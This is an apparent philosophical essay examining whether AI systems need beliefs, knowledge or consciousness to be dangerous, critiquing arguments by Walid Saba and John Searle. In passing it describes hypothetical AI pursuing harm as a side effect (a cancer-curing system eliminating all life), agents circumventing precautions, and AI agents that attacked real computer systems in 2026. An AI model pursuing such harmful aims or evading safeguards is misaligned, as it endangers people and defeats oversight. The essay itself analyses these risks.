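# Does an AI system need knowledge, beliefs and a grasp of truth to be dangerous?

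## The claim and the words it depends on

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot threaten people the way a hostile person can, because an AI system has no knowledge, beliefs or grasp of truth. Without these, they say, it cannot decide to harm anyone, so any damage it does is like damage done by a tool or in an accident.

The computer scientist Walid Saba wrote in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, a post on the *Communications of the ACM* blog, that superintelligent entities "must have mental states that represent knowledge, belief and truth", and that no machine yet has them. He argued that doing harm on purpose requires a plan, and that following a plan requires an ability to tell what is true. The philosopher John Searle reached a similar conclusion for a different reason, arguing that only a conscious mind could turn against us.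 In a 2014 book review, quoted in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014), Searle wrote that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

If the claim is right, people should fear a system without beliefs only as they fear a tool or a storm. Levine's *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* sums up Searle's position similarly, saying that computers endanger us only to the extent that we misuse them, as we can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. Familiar precautions against that kind of danger include training users, inspecting equipment and building high sea walls. These may not be enough against an opponent that can recognize a precaution and find a way around it.

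### Two meanings of "dangerous"

"Dangerous" has a wide and a narrow meaning. In the wide sense, a thing is dangerous if it can cause harm, as an avalanche can. In the narrow sense, it must be able to decide on harm and pursue it, as a person can who sets out to kill a neighbour. Saba intends the narrow sense. He sets aside hurricanes and earthquakes, along with the harm people do by misusing a rock, a knife or nuclear energy, because none of those things has intelligence. He is concerned with an entity that is "potentially dangerous (and not just something that can cause damage or harm)". His wording is not always consistent with this. He begins the numbered version of his argument by supposing that an entity "can cause harm", and near the end he concludes that language models "can never be harmful", which would be a much stronger claim in the wide sense.

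Professional threat assessors have run into the same ambiguity. The US Department of Homeland Security published its *Risk Lexicon* (DHS 2010) to settle its own vocabulary, but the document uses "threat" in both senses. The formal definition covers natural occurrences as well as people. Under "adversary", however, the lexicon notes that an adversary may intend harm without being capable of it, while a threat "possesses both intent and capability", which is the conventional pairing in the study of terrorism. It defines intent as "a state of mind or desire to achieve an objective". On a strict reading, then, something with no mind and no desires could never be a threat in the narrow sense, however large a hazard it was.

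A worked example in the same document, using invented numbers, illustrates how the two kinds of danger combine. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone tries to attack a facility. Guards fail to stop an attempt 10% of the time and security equipment fails 30% of the time, so the probability of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0015. The probability of a natural disaster is 0.2. The chance of damage from either is therefore 1 − (0.8 × 0.9985) = 0.2012, and almost all of it comes from the natural disaster, which involves no intent.

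The sum treats every probability as fixed, though. An attacker, unlike an earthquake, can change the probabilities by responding to defenses. DHS calls this "threat shifting". For example, when police take over one street corner, the drug dealers set up a few blocks away.

### Four sources of harm

It helps to sort sources of harm more finely. A *natural hazard*, such as an earthquake, is one that nobody made or aimed. A *misused tool*, such as a knife in a stabbing, does harm because a person uses it harmfully or carelessly. In an *automation failure*, a machine acts without a person's decision at each step and does harm that nobody intended. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy describes a mild example from his own house. A valve stuck open, so hot water kept flowing after the controller signalled for it to stop, and the upstairs rooms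 overheated. Nothing in the system registered the failure.

The remaining source is a *goal-directed system*, one that adapts its actions to circumstances in order to bring about a particular outcome. Attackers who find barriers around one government building and turn to the unprotected one beside it are an example. Nobody in the dispute denies that an AI system can be a misused tool (a fraudster can write letters with one) or that automated systems fail. The dispute is about whether an AI system could do harm as the attackers do, and whether it would need beliefs to do so.

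The US Department of Homeland Security calls risks "adaptive" if humans cause them intentionally, since people can change their behaviour in reaction to countermeasures. It calls risks from natural and technological hazards "non-adaptive", since the characteristics of those hazards do not change in reaction to anything. These definitions put every machine in the non-adaptive category, so they can't be used to ask whether an AI system needs knowledge, beliefs and a grasp of truth to be dangerous.

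Pathogens sometimes evolve resistance to a vaccine, which is a difficult case for that claim. Copying errors produce variants, and the antibodies raised by the vaccine recognise some variants less well than others. The less recognised variants infect more people and leave more copies, and after enough rounds their lineage spreads among the vaccinated. This happens without any individual virus doing anything clever or containing any representation of the vaccine.

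Yet the pathogen changes in response to what people do about it, much as the drug dealers do. Its lineage comes close to fitting the definition of a goal-directed system, because its traits shift with circumstances and the regular result is that it keeps spreading. But selection works only by discarding what has already failed, whereas a burglar can think of the window before trying it. The pathogen is probably best left as a borderline case, because it gets round obstacles without having an internal state that stands for them, and the two usually go together.

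### Knowledge, belief and truth

Philosophers usually explain belief in terms of propositions. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) describes a proposition as what a sentence expresses, for instance that the Golden Gate Bridge is large. Propositions can be true or false. The sentence "it is raining" is true if it is raining, and this report needs no deeper account of truth.

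To believe a proposition is to take it to be true. Belief is only one of several attitudes a person can have to the same proposition. Chalmers gives the example of an AI system that believes a war has broken out, which is very different from having the war as its goal. Belief also comes in degrees. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance of rain today has what philosophers call a credence of 0.25 that it will rain.

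Knowledge asks for more than belief. On the textbook account, a person knows something only if it is true, she believes it, and she has good grounds for believing it. A gambler who feels certain about a horse, and turns out to be right, did not know that it would win. (Philosophers have argued for decades about what else knowledge requires. Little here turns on the answer.)

"A grasp of truth" is vaguer than any of these. In a modest sense, a system grasps truth if its internal states change when the relevant facts change. In a more demanding sense, it must be able to consider whether its own beliefs are correct. Saba often means the demanding sense, as when he writes that humans can contemplate what they believe, and even what they believe they think. McCarthy distinguished the two senses. He thought that quite simple machines have beliefs, but that the machines of his day rarely had beliefs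 about beliefs. He expected programs to need those once they had to reason about what they did not know and where to find it.

### Three accounts of belief

What would settle whether a machine believes something? That depends on which of three accounts of belief one holds.

A *functional belief* is an internal state that represents how things are and guides what the system does, whether or not the system feels anything. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) describes one such view, on which an AI system believes something if it has certain internal representations of it. Chalmers notes that engineers already speak of a system's "models" and "goals", and that these words are less contentious because they do not seem to require a mind.

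In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) looks instead at whether we can predict a machine by treating it as a believer. He distinguishes three ways of predicting anything. The *physical stance* relies on what a thing is made of and the laws of physics, as when a cook foresees what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. The *design stance* is a shortcut that assumes a thing works as its maker designed it to. Almost anyone can use it to tell when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether the clock has springs or chips inside. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its position and purpose, then what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. People predict each other this way all the time, and it is also the practical way to play against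 a chess computer.

Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and that there is nothing more to believing. The obvious worry is that this definition makes everything a believer. Dennett raises it himself, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. If we suppose that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can predict perfectly that it will not move. He answers that everyone already knew it would not move, so the supposed beliefs add no predictive power and the lectern does not qualify.

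A harder worry is that belief now seems to depend on how clever the observer is. Dennett replies that observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but their choice doesn't determine whether it works. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone and have no use for the stance. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and foresee each motion of his fingers on the telephone. But he could have placed the order with many different motions, with the same effect on the market. Dennett argues that Martians who missed this would have missed something real, which people pick out by talking about beliefs and desires.

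For Searle, all of this is irrelevant, because only a conscious mind can have a *conscious belief*, the kind of belief that matters to him. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) attributed the difference between minds and programs to the brain's causal powers, which he thought no program could supply merely by running. His later writing emphasized consciousness. People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, but Searle considered this only a metaphor, which they use because tools are extensions of human purposes. He thought real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and saw no sense in asking which of these a door's beliefs might be.

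### McCarthy's thermostat

The three accounts disagree about a very simple machine, the thermostat. McCarthy describes one that turns the heating off when the room is a degree too warm, turns it on when the room is a degree too cold, and otherwise does nothing. He credits it with exactly three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too warm or fine) and one goal, that the room should be fine. It has no beliefs about anything else, even whether the heating is on. It doesn't understand the concept of cold either, and the words used to state its beliefs are those of the people describing it.

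McCarthy admitted that he chose the thermostat example "partly as a provocation", but he also had a method for ascribing beliefs. He writes *B*(*s*, *p*) for the statement that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. Anyone may propose a scheme that matches states with sentences, and McCarthy judges each scheme as a whole. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent and change sensibly with new information, and the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two schemes account for the behaviour and the internal changes equally well, the one that ascribes fewer beliefs is better, so we ascribe none to stones. The thermostat passes this test, though McCarthy concedes that an engineer learns very little from applying it, because the device is easy to understand without ascribing beliefs to it.

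His verdict looks fair if "belief" means functional belief, because something inside the thermostat varies with the room's temperature and switches the furnace accordingly. Chalmers makes almost the same judgement, that a thermostat may lack beliefs in the ordinary sense but plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as a goal.

From the intentional stance, even a thermostat can be said to have beliefs, though only barely, and having beliefs is a matter of degree. Dennett calls the thermostat about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention. The same mechanism, connected to other equipment, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to insist that its states are about heat. He then imagines giving it an eye that can pick out shivering people, enough geography to conclude that a room in Winnipeg in December is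 probably cold, and the ability to choose its own fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to think of any other job the device could do, until at some point it is natural to say that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in.

Not everyone on Dennett's side would accept the plain version. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes that talk of beliefs is justified when it unites behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, whereas a description of a thermostat's one mechanism covers everything it does.

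If only conscious belief counts, the thermostat has none. Searle quoted McCarthy's remark and replied that the study of the mind begins from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this is false. He acknowledged that he was asserting this without arguing for it. McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, answered that he had never meant to include telephones and light switches. He thought it proper to ascribe beliefs only where they are the best way to express what someone knows about a system, as when a parent tells a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He compared ascribing beliefs to thermostats with counting 0 and 1 as numbers. Nobody would invent arithmetic for the sake of 0 and 1, but a theory of number that left them out would be worse.

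Everyone in this debate agrees on how a thermostat works, but whether it has beliefs depends on what "belief" means. A thermostat has a belief in the functional sense, barely counts as a believer from the intentional stance, and has no conscious beliefs. Anyone who claims that an AI system "has no beliefs" therefore needs to say which kind they mean.

### Language models and language-model agents

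The AI systems at issue today are mostly language models, programs that take in text and compute which *token* (usually a short word or part of one) is likely to come next. A model produces whole sentences by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Engineers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of human writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Then, as Ward describes, they usually train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, so that it behaves in ways people prefer. Saba calls the result a statistical model of the regularities in linguistic communication.

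By itself such a model only returns text. A *language-model agent* is a language model that runs in a loop, uses software tools and reads their results. A surrounding program gives the model a task, and the model's output may include a command, such as to search the internet or run code. The program carries out the command and adds the result, including any error message, to the text, from which the model computes its next output. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. The model therefore receives some evidence when a command fails, whereas the controller in McCarthy's house received none when its valve stuck. Saba's post concerns what he calls "passive" language models, which produce an answer and stop.

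## Walid Saba's argument that harm requires a plan and a grasp of truth

Saba, a research scientist at Northeastern University, probably published his post in late May 2023, about two months after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. The post is undated, but Communications of the ACM lists it among its blog entries two places after *A Turning Point for U.S. AI Policy*, which the lawyer Marc Rotenberg wrote the week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the US Senate. The hearing was on 16 May 2023, according to Bradley's *U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Historic Hearing on AI Regulation* (2023).

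Saba addresses the post to Aunt Edna, an imaginary person of ordinary common sense whom he borrows from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A talking speaker on her daughter's coffee table frightens her until she realises that it only matches sounds to set actions. Then she sees officials on the news questioning worried experts about AI, and nobody can calm her down. Saba wants to reassure her, but he also calls the technology a monumental achievement and even thinks that language models refute many older arguments against the possibility of machine intelligence. He therefore has to explain why such impressive systems can't turn against people.

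After setting aside storms and misused tools, Saba finds that reason in the mental states he thinks superintelligence requires. He says that only humans have them "as of now". Humans also have beliefs, desires and intentions, which he thinks are necessary for deciding to be harmful.

Someone who thinks language models have beliefs of a kind will deny this. Saba's argument about plans is more interesting because it starts from what carrying out any plan requires.

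### The argument step by step

Saba starts by supposing that an entity *E* can cause harm. He argues that *E* would have to devise a plan to do so, with a series of subgoals. Before moving on to the next subgoal, *E* would have to know that it had accomplished the current one, since otherwise it might still be stuck there. To know that, it would have to know what is true now that was not true before. But Saba holds that *E* cannot decide what is true, and he concludes that it cannot cause harm.

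Three claims carry the weight:

- The *plan premise*: to cause harm, an entity must devise a plan whose goal is harm.
- The *tracking premise*: following a plan requires knowing which subgoals one has achieved.
- The *truth premise*: language models cannot tell what is true from what is not.

Imagine a baker who wants to spoil a rival's cake before a village competition. She plans to wait until the rival leaves the kitchen, replace the sugar in the jar with salt, and leave before the rival returns. The plan premise requires this kind of plan. The tracking premise also looks right in her case, because she has to find out whether the kitchen is empty before she goes in, and she shouldn't leave until the salt is in the jar.

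Suppose the baker is now in a corridor with no door or window into the kitchen. She has read every cookery book in the world, good and bad, and can describe in detail what a rival baker might be doing, but she can't find out whether this kitchen is empty. Saba thinks a language model is in roughly that position, or perhaps a worse one, since he doubts that it knows what is true even "inside" itself.

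The structure is easier to check in symbols. Write *H* for "*E* can cause harm", *P* for "*E* devises a plan to do harm", *K* for "*E* knows which subgoals it has achieved" and *T* for "*E* can tell what is true". The argument is then:

*H* → *P* → *K* → *T*; not *T*; therefore not *H*.

This form of argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the links or "not *T*", or show that a word changes its meaning between steps.

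### Harm without a harmful plan

If *E* is a hurricane, the plan premise implies that it cannot cause harm, because a hurricane devises no plan. Yet when Saba set hurricanes aside at the start, he accepted that they do cause harm. He can avoid the contradiction by taking "harm" to mean harm that somebody decides on, which is presumably what he had in mind. But the plan premise is then close to true by definition, and the conclusion is only that language models do not decide on harm. That is less reassuring than his wider claim that they "can never be harmful". The automatic systems behind the trading firm Knight Capital's losses in 2012 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes are good tests of the wider claim, since none of them planned to hurt anyone.

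Deliberate harm doesn't always take a plan with several steps, either. If the baker loses her temper and knocks the cake off the table, she decides on the harm and does it in one movement, with no *g2* to keep track of.

Harm can also be a side effect of a plan with some other goal. Suppose the rival's husband fumigates the kitchen for moths and ruins the cake. He planned carefully, checked every step and had nothing against the cake. The Week's *Could artificial superintelligence spell the end of humanity?* gives an AI version, in which a system built to fight cancer decides that the most efficient solution is to eliminate all biological life. This is pretty far-fetched as a forecast, but a counterexample to the plan premise only has to be coherent. This one is, because the goal is to end cancer and the deaths are a means to it.

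Saba could reasonably reply that *G* can be any goal at all. A system that set out to end cancer by ending life would still have to carry out many steps and check each one, so if language models can't check their steps, they can't carry out that plan either.

But this answer leads to a worse problem, because nothing in the argument after the plan premise depends on the goal being harmful. If the tracking and truth premises are correct, a language model cannot follow any plan in which one step has to succeed before the next begins, even a helpful one such as finding a bug in a program, fixing it, and running the tests to check the fix. Language-model agents now do this routinely. So one or both of those premises are false of them, at least in the sense of "know" and "true" that the argument needs.

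Saba could reply that the test program does the checking and the model only receives the result. That may be so, but an agent that relies on something else to check its work is no less dangerous. If the model and its tools can together detect when a step has worked, they can together follow a plan.

Arguments like Saba's were already familiar. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey from earlier that year, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) describe sceptics who list the many conditions an AI catastrophe would have to meet and point out that it would not happen if any one of them failed. They answer that AI is already harmful, and that even a benign machine is a disaster in the wrong hands. This wouldn't persuade Saba, who excludes misused tools from the start. It is more useful to ask whether each condition is necessary, and harm does not require the plan that Saba says it does.

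### What "know" has to mean

Saba first uses "knowledge" to mean reflection on one's own beliefs. He says that the mental state of "I know" does not even apply to a language model, because it only computes multiplications and weighted additions. When he discusses subgoals, however, he uses "knowing" to mean being able to tell that the subgoal *g1* is finished.

These are very different abilities. The baker has to notice that the kitchen is empty, but she doesn't have to contemplate her belief that it is empty. A washing machine can do the humbler thing. It takes in water until a pressure switch registers that there is enough, and only then starts to wash. It moves from one subgoal to the next on evidence, and nobody supposes that it reflects on anything. (It didn't devise the plan, of course. Its engineers did that.)

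People often use mental words in this undemanding way. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry points out that biologists call the markings on some moths' wings deceptive, although the moth "doesn't have the faintest clue what it's doing". He thinks deception requires something that stands to gain by it, in this case the moth's genes, but not a conscious intention. A bird that falls for the markings misses its meal whether or not the moth intended it.

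An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives a related answer to a different sceptic, who had claimed that most prophecies of AI doom rest on a false analogy between human and computer nature. Its author replies that writers on AI safety constantly warn against that analogy, and that many experts worry precisely because a superintelligence might work quite unlike a human mind. This is a good reply to anyone who insists that a dangerous machine must reflect on itself as people do, but it doesn't show that a machine could be dangerous without any beliefs.

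### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Saba closes with a joke that the "god fathers" of AI may know about language models but "apparently never heard of BDIs", meaning beliefs, desires and intentions. The philosopher Michael Bratman introduced the BDI model in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*.

Bratman argued that intentions have a function of their own, whereas many philosophers had hoped to explain them as some combination of belief and desire. Suppose a woman wants to visit her sister on Saturday but also wants to stay at home, and her beliefs about trains don't settle the matter. Once she forms the intention to go, she stops reconsidering the question every hour, starts working out how to get there, and turns down a lunch invitation for the same day because it conflicts with the trip. Her plan can stay incomplete (she hasn't chosen a train), and she will reconsider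 it if something important changes, such as a rail strike. Bratman thought that creatures with limited time to think need states like this because they can't recalculate everything at every moment.

In the early 1990s Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, computer scientists at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne, turned these ideas into a formal logic and a design for software. In a BDI program, the beliefs are stored information about the surroundings, the desires are the objectives it may pursue, and the intentions are the courses of action it has committed itself to. Their 1995 paper *BDI Agents: From Theory to Practice* describes a loop in which the program:

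1. generates options in response to recent events,
2. chooses among them and updates its intentions,
3. acts,
4. takes in new events from outside,
5. drops the goals and intentions it has achieved, and any that have become impossible.

The last step expresses Saba's tracking premise as code. Rao and Georgeff also distinguished degrees of commitment. An agent with "blind" commitment keeps an intention until it believes that it has achieved it, whereas a "single-minded" agent also gives up once it stops believing that it can succeed. In both cases the agent moves on when it *believes* that the step is done, and that belief may be false. If the baker adds salt that she has mistaken for sugar, she will think the step is done and move on. Her plan fails because her belief was wrong, even though she was able to follow the plan.

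One such program, OASIS, worked out a landing order for arriving aircraft in trials at Sydney airport. It explicitly stored beliefs about things like the wind, decades before the first chatbots based on large language models.

This history is a problem for Saba's argument. If the beliefs, desires and intentions of a BDI program count, then machines met his prerequisite long ago, and it is odd to list it among the things that only humans have. If he means something more, such as conscious reflection, then he no longer has a reason to think that a plan requires it. He asks how an entity could know that it was done with *g1* without being able to decide what is true, but a BDI program can tell by checking its belief store.

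Saba is right that language models have no explicit store of beliefs. A programmer can open a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program and read its current beliefs about the wind. What a language model has learned is spread across billions of weights, none of which means anything on its own. This makes any beliefs it has hard to find, but it doesn't show that it has none.

### Why the truth premise cannot support "never"

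In the post, Saba says little in defence of the truth premise beyond calling it a consequence of how neural networks work. He explains it further in *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (Saba, 2023), published that September, where he writes that language models can never tell factual from non-factual information because for them "all text was created equal". A model takes in encyclopedias, novels and conspiracy theories in the same form.

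That is a reason for doubt, but it can't settle the question. Training text doesn't mark nouns and verbs either, and Saba accepts in the same paper that language models grasp syntax and quite a bit of semantics. If a model can learn one unmarked distinction because it improves predictions, it might also learn the one between true and false. Researchers have since tested this by checking whether models' internal activity differs between true and false statements.

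The premise is also much broader than the argument requires. The baker could be hopeless at telling true history from false and still see that a kitchen is empty. To follow a plan, a system only has to detect a few particular changes, such as whether a file now exists. The corridor with no window is a fair picture of a model that is "passive", in Saba's word, because such a model produces its answer and gets no information about what happens next. A language-model agent gets the result of each command. It might still misread or ignore an error message, but that would be a failure to use the evidence properly, whereas Saba argued that it could have no evidence to use.

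Saba supports his claim that language models will always fail, whatever their size, with a set of test questions. In one, he gave the model a sentence about seeing Mary teach her little brother that 7 + 9 = 16, and asked whether he could replace 16 with √256, since the two are equal. The model answered yes, which is wrong because Mary was not teaching her brother about square roots. Expressions with the same value are not interchangeable in a sentence about what someone teaches, thinks or believes, which logicians call an *intensional* context. In another test, the model interpreted "Put the book on the table in the briefcase" as if the table were inside the briefcase.

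These are real mistakes, and the one about Mary is relevant, since a system that makes it will reason badly about what other people believe. But Saba prints only one reply to each question, from 2023 models, and a wrong answer shows only that a model can go wrong. His "always" rests on the claim that neural networks handle only numerical values and so cannot represent two ways of referring to the same thing. This doesn't follow, because a network can represent "16" and "√256" by two different lists of numbers, as it does with any two phrases, and so need not treat them alike.

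Saba has not softened his position since. Saba (2024), in *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'*, says that language models will often fail at reasoning about time and possibility as well. Reasoning about time matters to the tracking premise because achieving a subgoal means making something true that was not true before. A month later, Saba (2024), in *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed*, argued that the usual tests overstate the models' ability, because the models were built to generate text and will always look impressive when they do. He prefers to give a model a passage and ask it questions about the passage's meaning. He says that models tested this way make only superficial inferences, which are by-products of memorising huge amounts of text. If he is right, an agent will sometimes misunderstand its instructions or the evidence it gets back, which would make it clumsier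 but would not make every plan impossible.

Even if Saba is right about neural networks and no language model will ever be able to tell what is true, it doesn't follow that the danger of superintelligent AI is fiction, as he says in the subtitle of his post. By his own definition, a superintelligent entity would have mental states that represent truth, so the truth premise could not apply to it. At most he has shown that language models are not superintelligent. He also proposes to fix their defects by learning from language in the same bottom-up way but building the model out of explicit symbols whose workings people can inspect. If he succeeded, the resulting machine would lack the defect that he thinks makes language models harmless. He tells Edna that we are "light years" from a superintelligent being that could hurt us, but he doesn't estimate how long it would take to build one.

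If danger includes accidents, Saba's premise about truth counts against his reassurance, because the less a system can tell what is true, the more hazardous it will be for people who rely on it, even though it will be worse at scheming. He expects wrong inferences to hinder the use of language models in finance, the courts and healthcare, where mistakes are expensive or worse. He also concedes in the post that gullible users can come to harm by trusting what a model tells them.

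### A repaired version of the argument

A better argument can be made from the same ideas. To keep pursuing a harmful outcome and adapt as circumstances change, a system needs functional beliefs that track the world. So if it has no such beliefs about some matter, it cannot pursue harm in this way when success depends on that matter.

The word "sustained" excludes the cake knocked off the table in a temper. The word "adaptive" excludes the hurricane, and also a baker who has noticed that her rival always goes out at three and who walks in at three without checking whether she has left. The harmful outcome no longer has to be the goal, so the case of the husband with his fumigator now counts. A functional belief only has to represent how things are and guide what the system does, so the argument no longer depends on anyone's ability to reflect.

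There is a simple reason to accept the main premise. Let *s* stand for everything in the system that can affect its next action, including its sensory input, and let the action be *f*(*s*). The baker should enter the kitchen if it is empty and wait if it is occupied. If *s* is the same in both cases, so is *f*(*s*), and she makes the wrong choice in one of them. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because she would then sometimes choose wrongly in both. To choose correctly and reliably, she needs something in her that varies with the facts and guides what she does, which is more or less what a functional belief is.

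This doesn't establish much. A sensor reading would be enough, and McCarthy's thermostat has one. The baker needs more than a sensor when she can't see the relevant fact. Salt looks like sugar, so once she has filled the jar, she needs some record of having done it. In a language-model agent, the growing text of commands and results can serve as that record. A recent theorem addresses the further question of whether a system that reliably reaches distant goals must contain a world model, meaning a predictive model of how its surroundings change in response to its actions.

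The vaccine-resistant pathogen is still a difficult case for the repaired premise. Its lineage persistently gets around an obstacle, adapting as it goes, with no internal state that represents the obstacle. The premise therefore has to be limited to systems that adjust *during* an attempt, as the baker does when she hears footsteps, and exclude populations that adapt because the members that fail die out.

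Unlike Saba's original, the repaired argument supports no conclusion about language models until somebody shows that they lack the relevant beliefs. Experiments on whether models represent truth are directly relevant. So is the conduct of the AI agents that attacked real computer systems in 2026, because it is evidence of whether they noticed which of their steps had worked. The answer may differ by subject, since an agent could track the files on a network closely while being wrong about whose network it is.

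## John Searle's argument that only a conscious mind could turn on us

Saba's reassurance depends on something that language models supposedly can't do, whereas Searle was willing to grant that machines could do almost anything. In a review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books, he assumed for the sake of argument that computers would achieve everything Kurzweil predicted. He said this had no bearing on whether they had minds, so building a more capable machine would not refute him.

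In October 2014, The New York Review of Books published *What Your Computer Can't Know*, Searle's review of books by two philosophers, Luciano Floridi's *The 4th Revolution* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom warned in his book that machines far more intelligent than people might one day destroy us. Searle replied that the prospect of computers doing this "all by themselves" was not a real danger.

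### From the Chinese room to "no real danger"

Searle's case rests on a thought experiment he published in 1980, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He finds the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it gives as a reply, and passes them back. If the rules are good enough, the people outside will think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, although the man doesn't understand a word. A computer running a program also handles symbols by their shape alone, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough to produce understanding. Some critics answered that the whole room understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors, and he would still understand no Chinese.

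The 2014 review also distinguishes two kinds of fact. According to The Hedgehog Review (2014), mountains and molecules exist whatever anyone thinks, whereas money and marriage depend on people's attitudes. Searle puts machine computation in the same category as money. "Computer" once meant a person who did sums, and when such a person adds 2 and 2, she really is adding. The electrical changes in a pocket calculator count as adding only because somebody can interpret them that way. In a passage quoted in New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), he says there is "no psychological reality at all" to what happens inside the calculator.

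Searle argues that real beliefs, desires and motives require consciousness, and that no program produces consciousness merely by running. He concludes that a superintelligent computer would have no motives and so couldn't set out to destroy anybody.

Searle would have said the same of today's language models, which are neural networks. In the Kurzweil review he pointed out that a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a neural network can. The man in the room could in principle work through a language model by hand, though it would take him an enormous amount of time.

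Searle accepts that machines can think. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, he says that humans are biological machines and that, for all we know, someone could build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. The 2014 review compares such a machine to an artificial heart, which needs no muscle tissue but does have to pump blood. An artificial brain would likewise have to produce consciousness, which a computer model of a brain only simulates. Searle's reassurance therefore doesn't cover a machine that did produce consciousness, since that machine could presumably hate us as sincerely as a person can.

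It might also be hard to tell whether we had built a conscious machine. Searle admitted that he couldn't prove that a computer isn't conscious, just as he couldn't prove that his chair isn't. Levine, who is sympathetic to him, notes that Searle doesn't directly answer people who think consciousness emerges from sufficiently complex information processing. Levine thinks they would have to argue for that view, since a mouse can feel fear and a laptop apparently can't. If they are right, a big enough computer might become conscious without anyone intending it.

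Searle's critics on the question of danger mostly don't rely on that possibility. They are willing to grant him everything he says about minds.

### Whether behaviour is enough

Searle considers the objection that appropriate behaviour is enough, and agrees that for many purposes it is. If a computer can fly aircraft, drive cars and win at chess, it doesn't matter that it is "totally nonconscious". But people who fear a *maliciously motivated* superintelligence are worried about its motive, he says, and the motive can't be real without consciousness.

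If we accept Searle's account of motives, a machine that isn't conscious has none, so it can't kill anyone out of malice. But to conclude that we are safe from the machine, and not only from malice, Searle must also assume that only a real motive could lead it to do what a malicious machine would do. His own examples count against this assumption. If an autopilot can reach a runway without really wanting to, it is hard to see why a computer would need a real desire to bring about any other result.

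His treatment of chess has the same difficulty. In the Kurzweil review, he imagined putting a man who doesn't know chess in the room and giving him symbols that, unknown to him, stood for positions on a board. Searle said that with a skilfully written rule book, the man would win games without understanding any chess. Even if he was right, the man's opponents would still lose. Searle held that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, didn't literally play chess either. He said it examined 200 million positions a second and scored them on about 8,000 factors.

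*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, uses this example against Searle. Suppose you are trapped on a giant chessboard and Deep Blue is steering a robotic knight that can crush you. You would care about which outcomes the computer tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, and much less about whether it technically counts as a chess player.

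Whether simulated malice can hurt anyone depends on what the simulation produces. A defender of Searle could cite his comparison with digestion, in which a perfect computer simulation of a stomach won't digest a pizza, to argue that simulated malice is harmless too. But a simulated chess player produces real moves, and the commands a computer sends to a bank, a valve or another computer are real in the same way and can do harm.

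Several writers set consciousness aside for this sort of reason. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers stipulated that intelligence should be measured wholly by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces or is disposed to produce. This definition can't refute Searle, and Chalmers didn't claim that it could. He used it to argue that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. He argues separately that a system with the same internal computational structure as ours would also have a mind. Bostrom also set consciousness aside in *Superintelligence*. MIRI quotes him as saying that his definition is "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In a footnote, he adds that he thinks a machine could have true intentionality (thoughts that are really about things), but that this seems irrelevant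 to the book's concerns. Searle's review mentions neither passage.

Searle remarked that if engineers don't get the inner mental processes right, the resulting behaviour is irrelevant. Hibbard, a computer scientist, replied that Searle "has this backwards", since the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. That is a little unfair, because Searle was discussing how to build an artificial brain, and behaviour might well be irrelevant to whether someone has succeeded. Hibbard is more convincing when he says that a self-driving car is already dangerous enough for Google to go to great lengths to make it safe, and that computers running the whole world economy would be far more dangerous.

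Floridi agrees with Searle that digital systems can't think or know, but he didn't find this comforting. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that machines "no cleverer than a toaster" outperform us at more and more tasks because we have rebuilt our surroundings to suit them. He thought the pressing problem was what those surroundings enable the machines to do. In his published reply, Searle discussed the nature of information but didn't address this point.

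### Aims that no programmer chose

Searle did find it easy to imagine a conscious mind programming robots "to kill every recognizable human in sight". By his own account these robots would have no motives, yet they could find and kill people. He distinguished them from Bostrom's machines because a person gave them their aim, which makes this a case of misuse. The dispute is then about whether a computer could pursue a harmful aim that nobody gave it.

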